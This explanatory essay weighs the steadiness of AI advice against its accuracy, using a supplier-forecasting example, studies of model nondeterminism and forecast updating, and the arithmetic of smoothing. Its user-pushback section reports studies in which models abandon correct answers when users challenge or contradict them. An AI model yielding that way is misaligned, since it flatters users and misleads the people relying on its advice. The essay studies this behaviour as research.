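# Should AI advice be made less volatile at some cost in accuracy?

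## What it means to make AI advice less volatile

An AI adviser is a system that a person consults before making a decision. Its advice usually consists of a recommendation, which is the action it advises, and a stated confidence, which is the probability or degree of certainty it reports. Either can change when the person asks the same question again, when new evidence comes in, or when the developer replaces the model. Volatility is how much and how often advice on the same question changes. Designers can reduce it in several ways, some of which make the advice less accurate. Whether the lost accuracy is justified depends on why the advice was changing and on what the user does when it changes.

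For example, a purchasing manager at a factory might buy a component from a single supplier. Each morning an AI adviser estimates how likely the supplier is to miss the next delivery. If the estimate is above 50%, the manager orders a backup from another firm at a higher price, and otherwise waits. If the estimate crosses 50% several times in the fortnight before the delivery, the manager orders, cancels, pays a fee and orders again, and after a few months of this may stop reading the estimates. A designer could make the estimate change less from day to day, but the same adjustment would also keep it too low on the morning after a flood at the supplier's plant.

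The manager is invented, but real systems do roughly the adviser's job. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) describes a language model trained on 4,972 questions about supply shocks. Each question came with recent news about a country or a product, and the model had to estimate the probability that an index of supply disruption would rise sharply in the following month.

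### Three ways the advice can change

AI advice can change between repeated queries without any new information. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models often changed their answers when challenged, when the question was slightly reworded, or when someone asked the identical question again. The confidence that models state can vary too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts for a "probability" with prompts for a "confidence", on scales up to 1, 10 or 100%, and found that the figures depended on the prompt, though larger models were more consistent.

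Advice can also change because new evidence arrives, as a forecast should. If dockworkers call a strike at the supplier's port, the probability of a missed delivery should rise, and an adviser can raise it too little or too much. Revising by the right amount is different from getting the final answer right. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested how language models revise by comparing their revisions with those of human forecasters, using news that appeared after the models' training had ended. It found that the models had basic difficulties with updating.

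Advice can also change between model versions. A new model may score better on average but fail on some questions that the old one answered correctly. Researchers call these losses negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026) study them in small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one of their examples, the older of two Qwen models correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. Negative flips also occur in large commercial models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, a 2026 study of models that judge search results, measured how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded where its 3.5 successor failed. The rate was 4.8% with a direct prompt and 11.5% with one that led the model through a rubric.

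The manager sees one number each morning. If it has risen ten points since the day before, the cause might be a port strike, a random draw or a software update, and the manager can't tell which from the number alone.

### The probability and the recommendation

Because the manager's 50% line converts a probability into an action, a rise in the estimate from 49% to 51% reverses the recommendation, while a much larger rise from 10% to 45% leaves it unchanged.

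For that reason a designer can steady the recommendation without steadying the probability, or the reverse. The adviser could keep reporting each day's probability unchanged but require a change of more than two points before advising the manager to cancel an order. Or it could report a weekly average of the probability, which would move less from day to day, but the recommendation would still flip back and forth if the average hovered around 50%. With averaging, the user no longer sees the system's current estimate, but a steadier recommendation can be given alongside that estimate.

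### Noise, news and smoothing

Noise is change in advice that reflects no relevant new information, such as change caused by random sampling or wording. News is relevant new information that ought to change the advice. The contrast comes from economics. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied it to official estimates of American gross national product, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes early and then revises for years. At one extreme, an early estimate is the true figure plus measurement error, and later revisions remove noise. At the other, it is an efficient forecast, which already uses everything known at the time, and revisions add news.

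If the early figures are noisy, an unusually high one will tend to be revised down, so the estimate itself helps to predict its revision. If they are efficient forecasts, nothing known when they are published predicts the revision. Noisy estimates also become less variable as the errors are corrected, while efficient forecasts become more variable as news comes in, because a good forecast always varies less than the thing it forecasts. Mankiw and Shapiro found that the revisions were large but very nearly unpredictable, as expected when revisions reflect news. For real growth, the gap between the estimate published 15 days after the quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Large swings are therefore not in themselves evidence of a bad forecaster. The same check would work on the supplier adviser, given a long enough log of its daily figures.

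Smoothing is any method that makes displayed advice change less than the system's current best estimate, such as averaging today's figure with last week's or hiding every change smaller than five points. Smoothing can remove noise, which the manager doesn't need, but it can also delay news, which the manager does need. A simple average does both because it treats all changes alike.

Developers can also train a model to be steadier instead of adjusting its output afterwards. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) compares the two approaches, though steadiness there means fewer jumps in the forecast from one period to the next, not fewer revisions of the same forecast. Smoothing the finished forecasts could reduce the jumps more, while training for stability could keep more of the accuracy. The experiments tested only the forecasts, so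 they don't show whether any retailer would have saved money on inventory.

### Two measures of accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the adviser is well calibrated, then across all the mornings when it reported a 70% chance of a missed delivery, the supplier went on to miss about 70% of the deliveries. Calibration alone does not make advice useful. An adviser that reported the supplier's long-run average every day could be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide which week to order a backup.

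The Brier score captures more. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser reports a 70% chance of a missed delivery before each of ten deliveries, and the supplier misses seven. Each missed delivery scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the three that arrive scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. An adviser that reported 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

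These scores can be used to compare steady forecasts with ones that change. Turtel and colleagues tested their trained model on 452 later questions, about a tenth of which ended in a shock. Their baseline was a constant forecast, equal to the average rate of shocks in the training data, which scored 0.0952. GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025 that read the news for each question, did worse, at 0.1203. The trained model read the same news and scored 0.0791. The constant forecast was therefore more accurate than one that changed for poor reasons, but less accurate than one that changed for good reasons. Training also improved the model's calibration, reducing the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from about 17 percentage points to about 5.

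### What oversight asks of the manager

However accurate the advice is, the person who receives it makes the decision. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such reliance, describes the two ways to fail as over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

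When advice is a probability, it is hard to judge from one outcome whether the manager relied on it too much. Suppose the adviser reports a 60% chance that a delivery will be late, the manager orders a backup, and the delivery arrives on time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against grading reliance by outcomes, because two cases that looked identical beforehand can get opposite grades. It proposes that reliance is appropriate when the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would alone. That is the fairer test for a single delivery, but over hundreds of deliveries the manager can learn from the outcomes whether the adviser is worth following.

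Human oversight requires more than good average reliance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines it as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The manager has the power, because they can ignore the adviser and telephone the supplier. Knowledge is harder, because they must first notice that today's figure is wrong. European law has similar requirements for high-risk AI systems, which would not ordinarily include a purchasing tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override or disregard the output, and stay aware of automation bias.

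Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem the system didn't flag despite other evidence of it. Complacency is checking an automated system less when it seems dependable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

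Noticing errors is especially hard without feedback. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with assistants that had been helpful, unhelpful or mixed, and never learned who had been right. In the final trials, all three kinds of assistant moved people's confidence by about the same amount, between 43 and 46 percentage points. In a companion experiment where participants did get feedback, an assistant's record made a difference. The manager does get feedback from whether the parts arrive, but it comes late and one delivery at a time.

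### The case for each side

The first argument for steady advice is that changing plans costs money. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a seller of perishable goods who could order early and then revise the order twice, at rising cost. Two forecasters were equally accurate at every stage, but one always erred on the same side while the other swung from too high to too low. Over 10,000 simulated periods, the seller earned between 0.8% and 3.5% more profit with the steadier forecasts, except when all ordering was left to the last moment, where steadiness made no difference. Because the forecasters were equally accurate, the simulation shows that steadiness has value but not how much accuracy to give up for it. The argument for giving up some accuracy rests mainly on trust. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements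 in forecast stability* (2024) suggests that users who lose faith in a jumpy forecast may start correcting it by hand and make it worse, so a steadier but slightly less accurate forecast could work better in practice. Forecasters have long acted on this belief, and one told the economist William Nordhaus that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

The argument for letting advice change is that the changes carry information. A manager who sees a probability climb from 20% to 45% can ring the supplier or reserve capacity elsewhere before it reaches any threshold for action. Smoothing removes some of that warning. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined published forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests successive revisions tended to go in the same direction, as one would expect if forecasters were reporting their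 news gradually. Even noise can be useful to an overseer. If an adviser's answer swings widely when the manager repeats a question, the manager learns that the adviser has no firm basis for any of its answers, and a smoothed display would conceal this. An experiment with 308 people offers some support for the idea. Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. Those contradictions were easy to notice because they appeared within a single response, whereas a manager would have to remember the previous day's figure to notice that it had changed.

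## Why an AI's advice changes

Suppose the manager asks the adviser the same question twice in one morning and gets 44%, then 53%. Nothing has happened to the supplier, but the second answer is above the threshold for ordering a backup. A gap like this can come from how the model generates its answer, what the user or a search engine gives it, or how the developer trained it, and only some of these causes reflect new information.

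### Random sampling and hardware arithmetic

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, but at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one. If the model gives the token "40" a probability of 0.5 and the token "60" a probability of 0.3, repeated queries will return both figures, but the manager sees only one at a time and doesn't see the probabilities.

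Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the remaining variation to the way servers handle requests. A server usually processes many users' questions in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The manager's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were asking questions at the time. The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one different token early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

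*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect in token probabilities. It found that models with token probabilities close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive, and that short answers are affected less because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

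How much an AI's answers vary depends heavily on the task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) ran identical legal prompts 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings meant to keep the output as consistent as possible. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, 17–61% consistent on complex analysis of unfamiliar facts, and less than 26% consistent on complex research. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the conclusions alone probably varied less. Estimating whether a supplier will miss a delivery is more like the complex analysis than the multiple-choice questions.

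### The wording of the question

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far one sentence moves a model's stated probability, and how much the phrasing around that sentence matters. Each test began with a premise and a conclusion, then added a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and people holding umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The study tested 15 configurations, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On average, the new sentence moved the probability 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction.

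Jhang introduced the same sentence in two ways, as something the model had "learned" or as something that "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the second phrasing reduced the average move by 2 to 9 points. Some of that reduction is reasonable, because an anonymous report is weaker evidence than an established fact. But in seven of the configurations, the second phrasing also made more answers move in the wrong direction, which doubt about the source doesn't justify.

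The number also depends on how the developer asks for it. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at the ends of the scale fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. A software change the manager never hears about could therefore alter every figure on the screen.

Rewording a prompt without changing its content seems to matter less. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast events traded on prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The researchers gave five models a shorter version of the standard prompt, a longer one, and one rewritten by another model. Each model's Brier score changed by less than about 0.01, and the individual probabilities stayed similar. However, the standard prompt included the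 current market price, which may have kept the answers similar, and the supplier adviser has no such price to refer to.

### User pushback

Users often question an answer without giving a reason. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and asserting something false changed 15–34%.

Models differ widely around these averages. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral scenarios. Each model judged an action wrong or acceptable, then received a reply from the user and answered again. A control condition removed only the user's reply, to measure how often models change their verdicts simply because they answer twice. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points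 more often than in the control condition, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 25.5 points more often, and Claude Opus 5 showed no increase. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without giving an opinion, the increase was only 5 points for GPT-5 mini but 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who tested an adviser with only one kind of pushback could therefore easily pick the wrong model.

Pushback had the most effect on questions where the model's own repeated answers were split. Across ten of the models, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on those questions than on questions a model always answered the same way. The purchasing manager is most likely to question an estimate close to 50%, where a small change would reverse the recommendation.

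Pushback can also improve an answer, because a model may find a mistake when it looks again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives the condition for challenges to raise accuracy overall. Let *k* be the share of right answers that a model abandons when challenged, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If a fraction *a* of its first answers were right, challenging them all corrects a fraction (1 − *a*)*c* of the answers and makes a fraction *ak* wrong. Accuracy therefore rises only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

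In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned about 42% of their right answers when challenged and corrected 12–14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge improves accuracy only when fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right. In *Room to Reconsider*, giving models room to reason in full-length replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed the rate of abandoned right answers far less. So a manager can't tell from a reversal alone whether the adviser has found an error or given in to the questioning.

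### Retrieved documents and real evidence

Many advisers search the web before they answer. The search may return different articles each morning even if nothing has happened at the supplier, and the estimate can change as a result.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested how web search affects forecasts. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life, with and without search. Search made every model more accurate overall, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. The clearest failure was GPT-5.2 on political questions. Without search, its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was almost the same as that of the market price at the same moment, but with search it was 48% higher than the market's. The researchers suggest that political questions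 depend more on information that a public web search does not recover well.

However, large revisions are often improvements. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) followed 12 models as they researched events over time, and estimated how much new evidence had appeared between successive forecasts. The models' Brier scores improved by 0.007 on average in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence, and by 0.071 in the quarter with the most. A display that hid part of every revision would therefore hide the most improvement when there was the most new evidence.

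New information can also come from a closer reading of the question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities that two trained forecasting systems recorded during their research. On a set of simulated market questions, one system's Brier score improved from 0.187 to 0.153 between its first and last recorded estimates. In one case, the system made a useful revision after finding a clause in the rules for settling the question that changed which evidence counted. The supplier adviser might discover that the contract counts a delivery as on time if it arrives within two days of the date. It should then change its estimate, even though nothing has happened at the supplier's plant.

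### Randomness in training

A neural network starts training with random internal weights and receives the data in a random order. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce models that are equally accurate on average but give different answers in individual cases.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the size of this effect in models that predict patients' risk. They used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew, and data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatment. They trained each type of model 100 times and compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test patients. In one condition each run used a new sample of training data, and in the other only the random choices made during training differed. For each patient, they measured the range that contained the middle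 95% of the 100 predictions.

They conclude that in flexible models the random choices alone can move a patient's score about as much as resampling the whole dataset, but in their simulations the random choices have a smaller effect than resampling. The table gives the ranges for simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | Training cases | New data each run | Same data, random choices only |
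|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 500 | 49 points | 14 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 5,000 | 15 points | 9 points |
| Logistic regression, randomised training | 5,000 | 11 points | 11 points |
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 5,000 | 8 points | 0 points |

For the neural network, the spread from random choices was less than a third as large as the spread from new data when there were 500 training cases, and about 60% as large when there were 5,000. The two spreads were closest in a simple logistic regression trained with a randomised procedure, but the same kind of model had no spread from random choices when it was trained deterministically. The training procedure therefore matters as well as the size of the model. Even the smaller spreads are large for an individual patient. A spread of 9 points could change whether a doctor treats a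 patient or sends them home, and nothing about the patient would explain the difference.

Miller and Blume also counted how often two training runs disagreed about whether a patient's risk was above the treatment threshold of about 53% used in the simulation. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 60%, random choices alone made two neural networks disagree in 5–11% of comparisons. New training data made them disagree in 36–40% of comparisons when the networks were trained on 500 cases, and in 14–17% when they were trained on 5,000. Below a true risk of 30% or above 70%, random choices changed the decision less than 1% of the time. Standard accuracy figures did not reveal these disagreements, since all the models were right about 72–74% of the time.

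In the heart attack data, the threshold was much lower, at a 7% risk of death within 30 days. The neural networks' risk scores varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients were well above the threshold whichever model scored them, so the treatment decision often stayed the same.

The experiment used small networks, and retraining a leading language model 100 times to repeat it would cost far too much. Chance in training also wouldn't change the supplier adviser's figures on an ordinary morning, because the manager uses the same trained model until the developer replaces it. But the model's score for a borderline delivery may be partly due to that chance, and asking it again would not reveal this.

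### Whether models move far enough on news

A model can be sensitive to phrasing and still respond too weakly to events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compares models with human forecasters on EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, and each had at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers asked each model for a probability before and after showing it the news item. They tested six small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

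The models moved in the same direction (up, down or no change) as the human forecasters in only 22–35% of cases. The paper concludes that the models respond too little, but the evidence is weaker than it could be, partly because, as Jhang points out, the main results never directly compare the size of the models' moves with the size of the human ones. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while the scoring counted even the smallest human revision as a move. A model that would have gone from 62% to 65% might have had to repeat its first answer, and the scoring would have counted it as not responding. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model's agreement rose from 34% to 49%, so some of the weakness lies in turning a judgement into a number.

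He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a related fault in larger models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. If a forecast is efficient, it can't be used to predict the direction of its own next revision, a rule known as the martingale property. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate each model's position at each step of its reasoning, then calculated how strongly the starting position predicted the change. A positive score means that a model leaning towards yes tends to move further towards yes as it reasons.

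When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score on forecasting questions was 0.037, so a model that started 10 points higher than another would move about 0.4 points further upwards at each step. This effect is small, but it can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts. On contested opinions from an online debating forum, the average score was nearly three times as large. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

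The study by He and colleagues tested only how models' own reasoning affects their opinions, not how models respond to outside news. A model whose reasoning strengthens its first opinion may also discount a report of a strike, but the experiment does not show that it would.

Newer and larger models have a different weakness. They fall behind prediction markets as an event approaches. In TimeSeek, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 17% lower than the market's just after trading opened and 83% higher just before it closed. By then all ten models had scores at least 73% higher than the market's. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Prophet Arena, which covered 23 models and 1,367 events. Some leading models beat the market well before an event, but the market overtook them in the last hours.

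Underreaction could explain the late gap, but so could traders having more news. Traders watch events continuously, whereas the models in TimeSeek searched only at set times, and those in Prophet Arena all worked from one package of articles that a search agent had collected. The percentages also exaggerate the gap, because a market that is nearly certain and right has a Brier score close to zero, and even a small error by a model is large as a percentage of that.

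Prophet Arena provides more direct evidence from 100 of its events. Yang and colleagues took the outcomes that happened and compared the models' probabilities with the market prices. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market, even though they could see its prices, and the difference was clearest where the market was almost certain. But counting only outcomes that happened favours bolder forecasters, and caution is not always a mistake. Over the full set of events, GPT-5's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for the market's.

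*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gave models repeated rounds of experimental results and tracked their beliefs about which candidate was best. Every model overreacted to new data on every dataset. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games at first revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, but their revisions became less accurate and smaller as the game went on. Whether a model revises its beliefs too much or too little therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much text has already built up. A developer would have to test the adviser on its own past forecasts rather than assume either fault.

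### Overreacting and underreacting in one system

The two faults can occur together. In EvolveCast, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw one news item usually said the forecast should not change, even when the human forecasters had changed theirs. When the researchers gave it the whole sequence of news on a question, it remained cautious overall, but the extra text also led it to predict rises without a reason to. The number of cases where it predicted a rise and the human forecasters had not moved went from 221 to 278.

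Smoothing every change equally would reduce the jumps caused by rewording but worsen the adviser's underreaction to news. Suppose a port strike should raise the probability of a missed delivery from 30% to 70%, but the adviser raises it only to 56%. That is still high enough to recommend a backup. But if the display averages today's estimate with yesterday's, the manager sees 43% and waits, losing a day's warning of the strike. On most days, the benefit of averaging would be slight, such as cutting a 6-point jump caused by rewording to 3 points.

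## When smoothing improves accuracy and when it costs accuracy

In the port-strike example, averaging today's estimate with yesterday's delayed the manager's warning by a day, but averaging does not always do harm. If the adviser's daily figure contains noise, some smoothing makes the display both steadier and more accurate. If the figure is already the best available estimate, any smoothing makes the display less accurate, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

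### The cost of smoothing a good estimate

Let *p* be the right probability of a missed delivery given everything known this morning, and let *q* be the figure on the display. With probability *p* the supplier misses the delivery and the Brier score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* the delivery arrives and the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

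The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the adviser's expected score if it displays *p* itself, and (*q* − *p*)² is the added penalty for displaying *q* instead. Because the penalty is a square, small departures from *p* add little. A display that is 2 percentage points off adds 0.0004 to the expected score, and one that is 10 points off adds 0.01, which is 25 times as much.

The table follows the supplier adviser over five days. Each displayed figure is half the current estimate and half the previous day's displayed figure.

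| Day | Current estimate | Displayed figure | Added to expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | 37.5% | 0.006 |
| 3 | 35% | 36.3% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 60% | 48.1% | 0.014 |
| 5 | 75% | 61.6% | 0.018 |

The display is much steadier. Its daily changes add up to 34 points, compared with 65 for the estimate. But the estimate crosses the manager's 50% line on day 4 and the display crosses it on day 5, so the manager orders the backup a day late.

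Smoothing worsens the Brier score more on day 5 than on day 4, although on day 5 both figures recommend the same action. This differs from the effect on the manager because the increase in Brier score is proportional to the average loss across users with every possible threshold, and this manager has only one. The cost of the delay to the manager depends on prices. A 50% threshold makes sense if a backup costs half as much as a missed delivery, say $5,000 against $10,000. On day 4, waiting has an expected cost of $6,000 and ordering costs $5,000. Smoothing therefore cost the manager $1,000 on average if day 4 was the last chance to order, and nothing if the backup is just as cheap and quick on day 5.

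The formula holds only if the estimate is right given everything known, including the adviser's own earlier estimates. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each probability only on the latest signal. This forecaster is well calibrated but changes their mind far too often.

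For example, suppose an adviser starts at 50% and reads one independent report on each of two mornings, and each report points the right way three times in four. An adviser that forgets the first report by the second morning says 75% or 25% each day. It is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score on the second morning is 0.188, where lower is better. An adviser that combined the reports properly would say 90% or 10% when they agreed and 50% when they conflicted, for an expected score of 0.150. Averaging the forgetful adviser's two figures gives 0.164. Smoothing helps here because yesterday's figure reflects the first report, which today's figure leaves out.

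### Averaging several answers from the same morning

Random error in the adviser's figure raises the expected Brier score by a term of the same form. If the figure equals the right probability plus an error that averages zero, the increase equals the variance of the error. An error with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points adds 0.08², or 0.0064.

The designer can reduce this loss of accuracy by asking the model the same question several times each morning and displaying the average. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance of the error by *n*. Four answers therefore halve the standard deviation, from 8 points to 4, and cut the loss to 0.0016. On days without news, the typical change in the display from one morning to the next also falls, from about 11 points to about 6. Averaging doesn't delay warnings to the manager, because all four answers use that morning's news.

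Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 forecasting questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Averaging ten complete runs lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, an improvement of 6.6%. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between them, so this improvement implies that a single run typically differed from the system's average answer by about 10 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, averaging four runs would have achieved about five-sixths of the gain.

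Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If every run misreads the same clause in the supplier's contract, the average will contain that mistake, and the agreement between runs may make it look more reliable than it is.

### The best weight for the newest reading

Averaging across days is riskier, because the right answer may have changed since yesterday. A simple model shows how much of it is worthwhile. Let some quantity drift at random from day to day, and let the adviser's daily reading equal the quantity plus independent noise. The display is a weighted average:

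display today = *a* × reading today + (1 − *a*) × display yesterday.

A weight *a* of 1 means no smoothing, and lower weights mean more. Today's error in the display has two sources. One is yesterday's error plus the latest drift, which the display carries forward in the proportion 1 − *a*. The other is today's noise, which enters in the proportion *a*. If the daily drift and the noise both have a variance of 1, and the display has been running long enough for its error variance *V* to settle, then

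*V* = (1 − *a*)²(*V* + 1) + *a*²,

which gives

*V* = [(1 − *a*)² + *a*²] / [1 − (1 − *a*)²].

The next table shows this error variance at several weights, along with the variance of the display's daily changes, which measures its volatility.

| Weight on newest reading | Error variance | Variance of daily changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
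| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 0.16 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.618 makes the display both steadier and more accurate, so a designer has no reason to stop before 0.618. Below 0.618, the display keeps getting steadier but becomes less accurate, so the designer has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff. The display is still more accurate than the raw readings until the weight reaches one third, but at 0.3 it is less accurate.

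The best weight, *a*, depends on *r*, the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise. It is the positive solution of *a*² + *ra* − *r* = 0. For example, the best weight is 0.39 when the noise variance is four times the drift variance, and 0.83 when the noise variance is a quarter of the drift variance.

Asking the same question several times each morning and averaging the answers leaves less for smoothing across days to improve. If all the noise differs between runs, averaging four answers cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25. The error variance is then also 0.25 without any smoothing across days, compared with 0.62 for single answers smoothed with the best weight. Adding the best smoothing lowers it only to 0.21. A designer who can run the extra queries should do so before smoothing across days, because they bring most of the benefit without adding any lag.

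The model also assumes that the quantity drifts by similar amounts every day. News about a supplier is more likely to arrive in jumps, with weeks of nothing followed by a flood. If the flood should raise the probability from 20% to 70%, a display with a weight of 0.618 shows 51% on the first morning, which barely crosses the manager's line, and one with a weight of 0.5 shows 45%. A weight that works best on average can still be much too slow on the few days that matter most.

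### Telling noise from news

To choose a weight, the designer must know how much of the day-to-day change is noise. The designer can measure the noise directly by asking the same question repeatedly on one morning. If those answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the noise variance is 25. If the change between single answers on successive days has a standard deviation of 10 points, its variance is 100. Noise in the two answers accounts for 50 of that, so the remaining 50 reflects changes in the adviser's information. The drift variance is then twice the noise variance, and the best weight is 0.73.

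This method misses any error shared by all the answers from one morning, such as one caused by unrepresentative search results. It also can't show whether the adviser changes its estimate enough when news arrives. To check that, the designer needs a record of past estimates and a rule for how a good estimate changes over time.

The martingale property, which He and colleagues used to test models' reasoning, is such a rule. If an estimate uses everything known today, tomorrow's estimate must equal it on average. Suppose port negotiators will announce tomorrow whether their talks succeeded, and success and failure are equally likely. The probability of a missed delivery would be 60% after failure and 20% after success, so today's estimate should be 40%. An adviser that reported 30% today would have to raise its estimate by 10 points on average tomorrow, a correction it could have made today.

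The estimate can still change a lot. In this example, it will certainly move 20 points tomorrow, but nobody can predict the direction.

Nordhaus turned the rule into a test that needs only the forecasts. He called a forecast weakly efficient if it makes full use of the earlier forecasts in the series. Each revision and the final error should then be uncorrelated with all earlier revisions.

Noise and slow adjustment have opposite effects on successive revisions. Noise tends to make them reverse, since an unusually high figure usually comes back down. If the adviser's figure is pure noise around a fixed probability, the correlation between successive revisions is −0.5. An adviser that moves only halfway towards the right figure each day has to keep moving in the same direction, and its successive revisions have a correlation of +0.5. Nordhaus found positive correlations in nearly all of his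 tests, as slow adjustment would produce. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) likewise concluded that economic forecasters were slow to process new information, which is consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

The same correlations help in choosing a weight. In the drift model, the displayed figure's revisions tend to reverse if the weight is above the best one and to continue if it is below. At the best weight, the correlation is exactly zero. A designer could therefore lower the weight until revisions no longer tend to reverse. This takes a fair amount of data, because chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction with 100 daily revisions.

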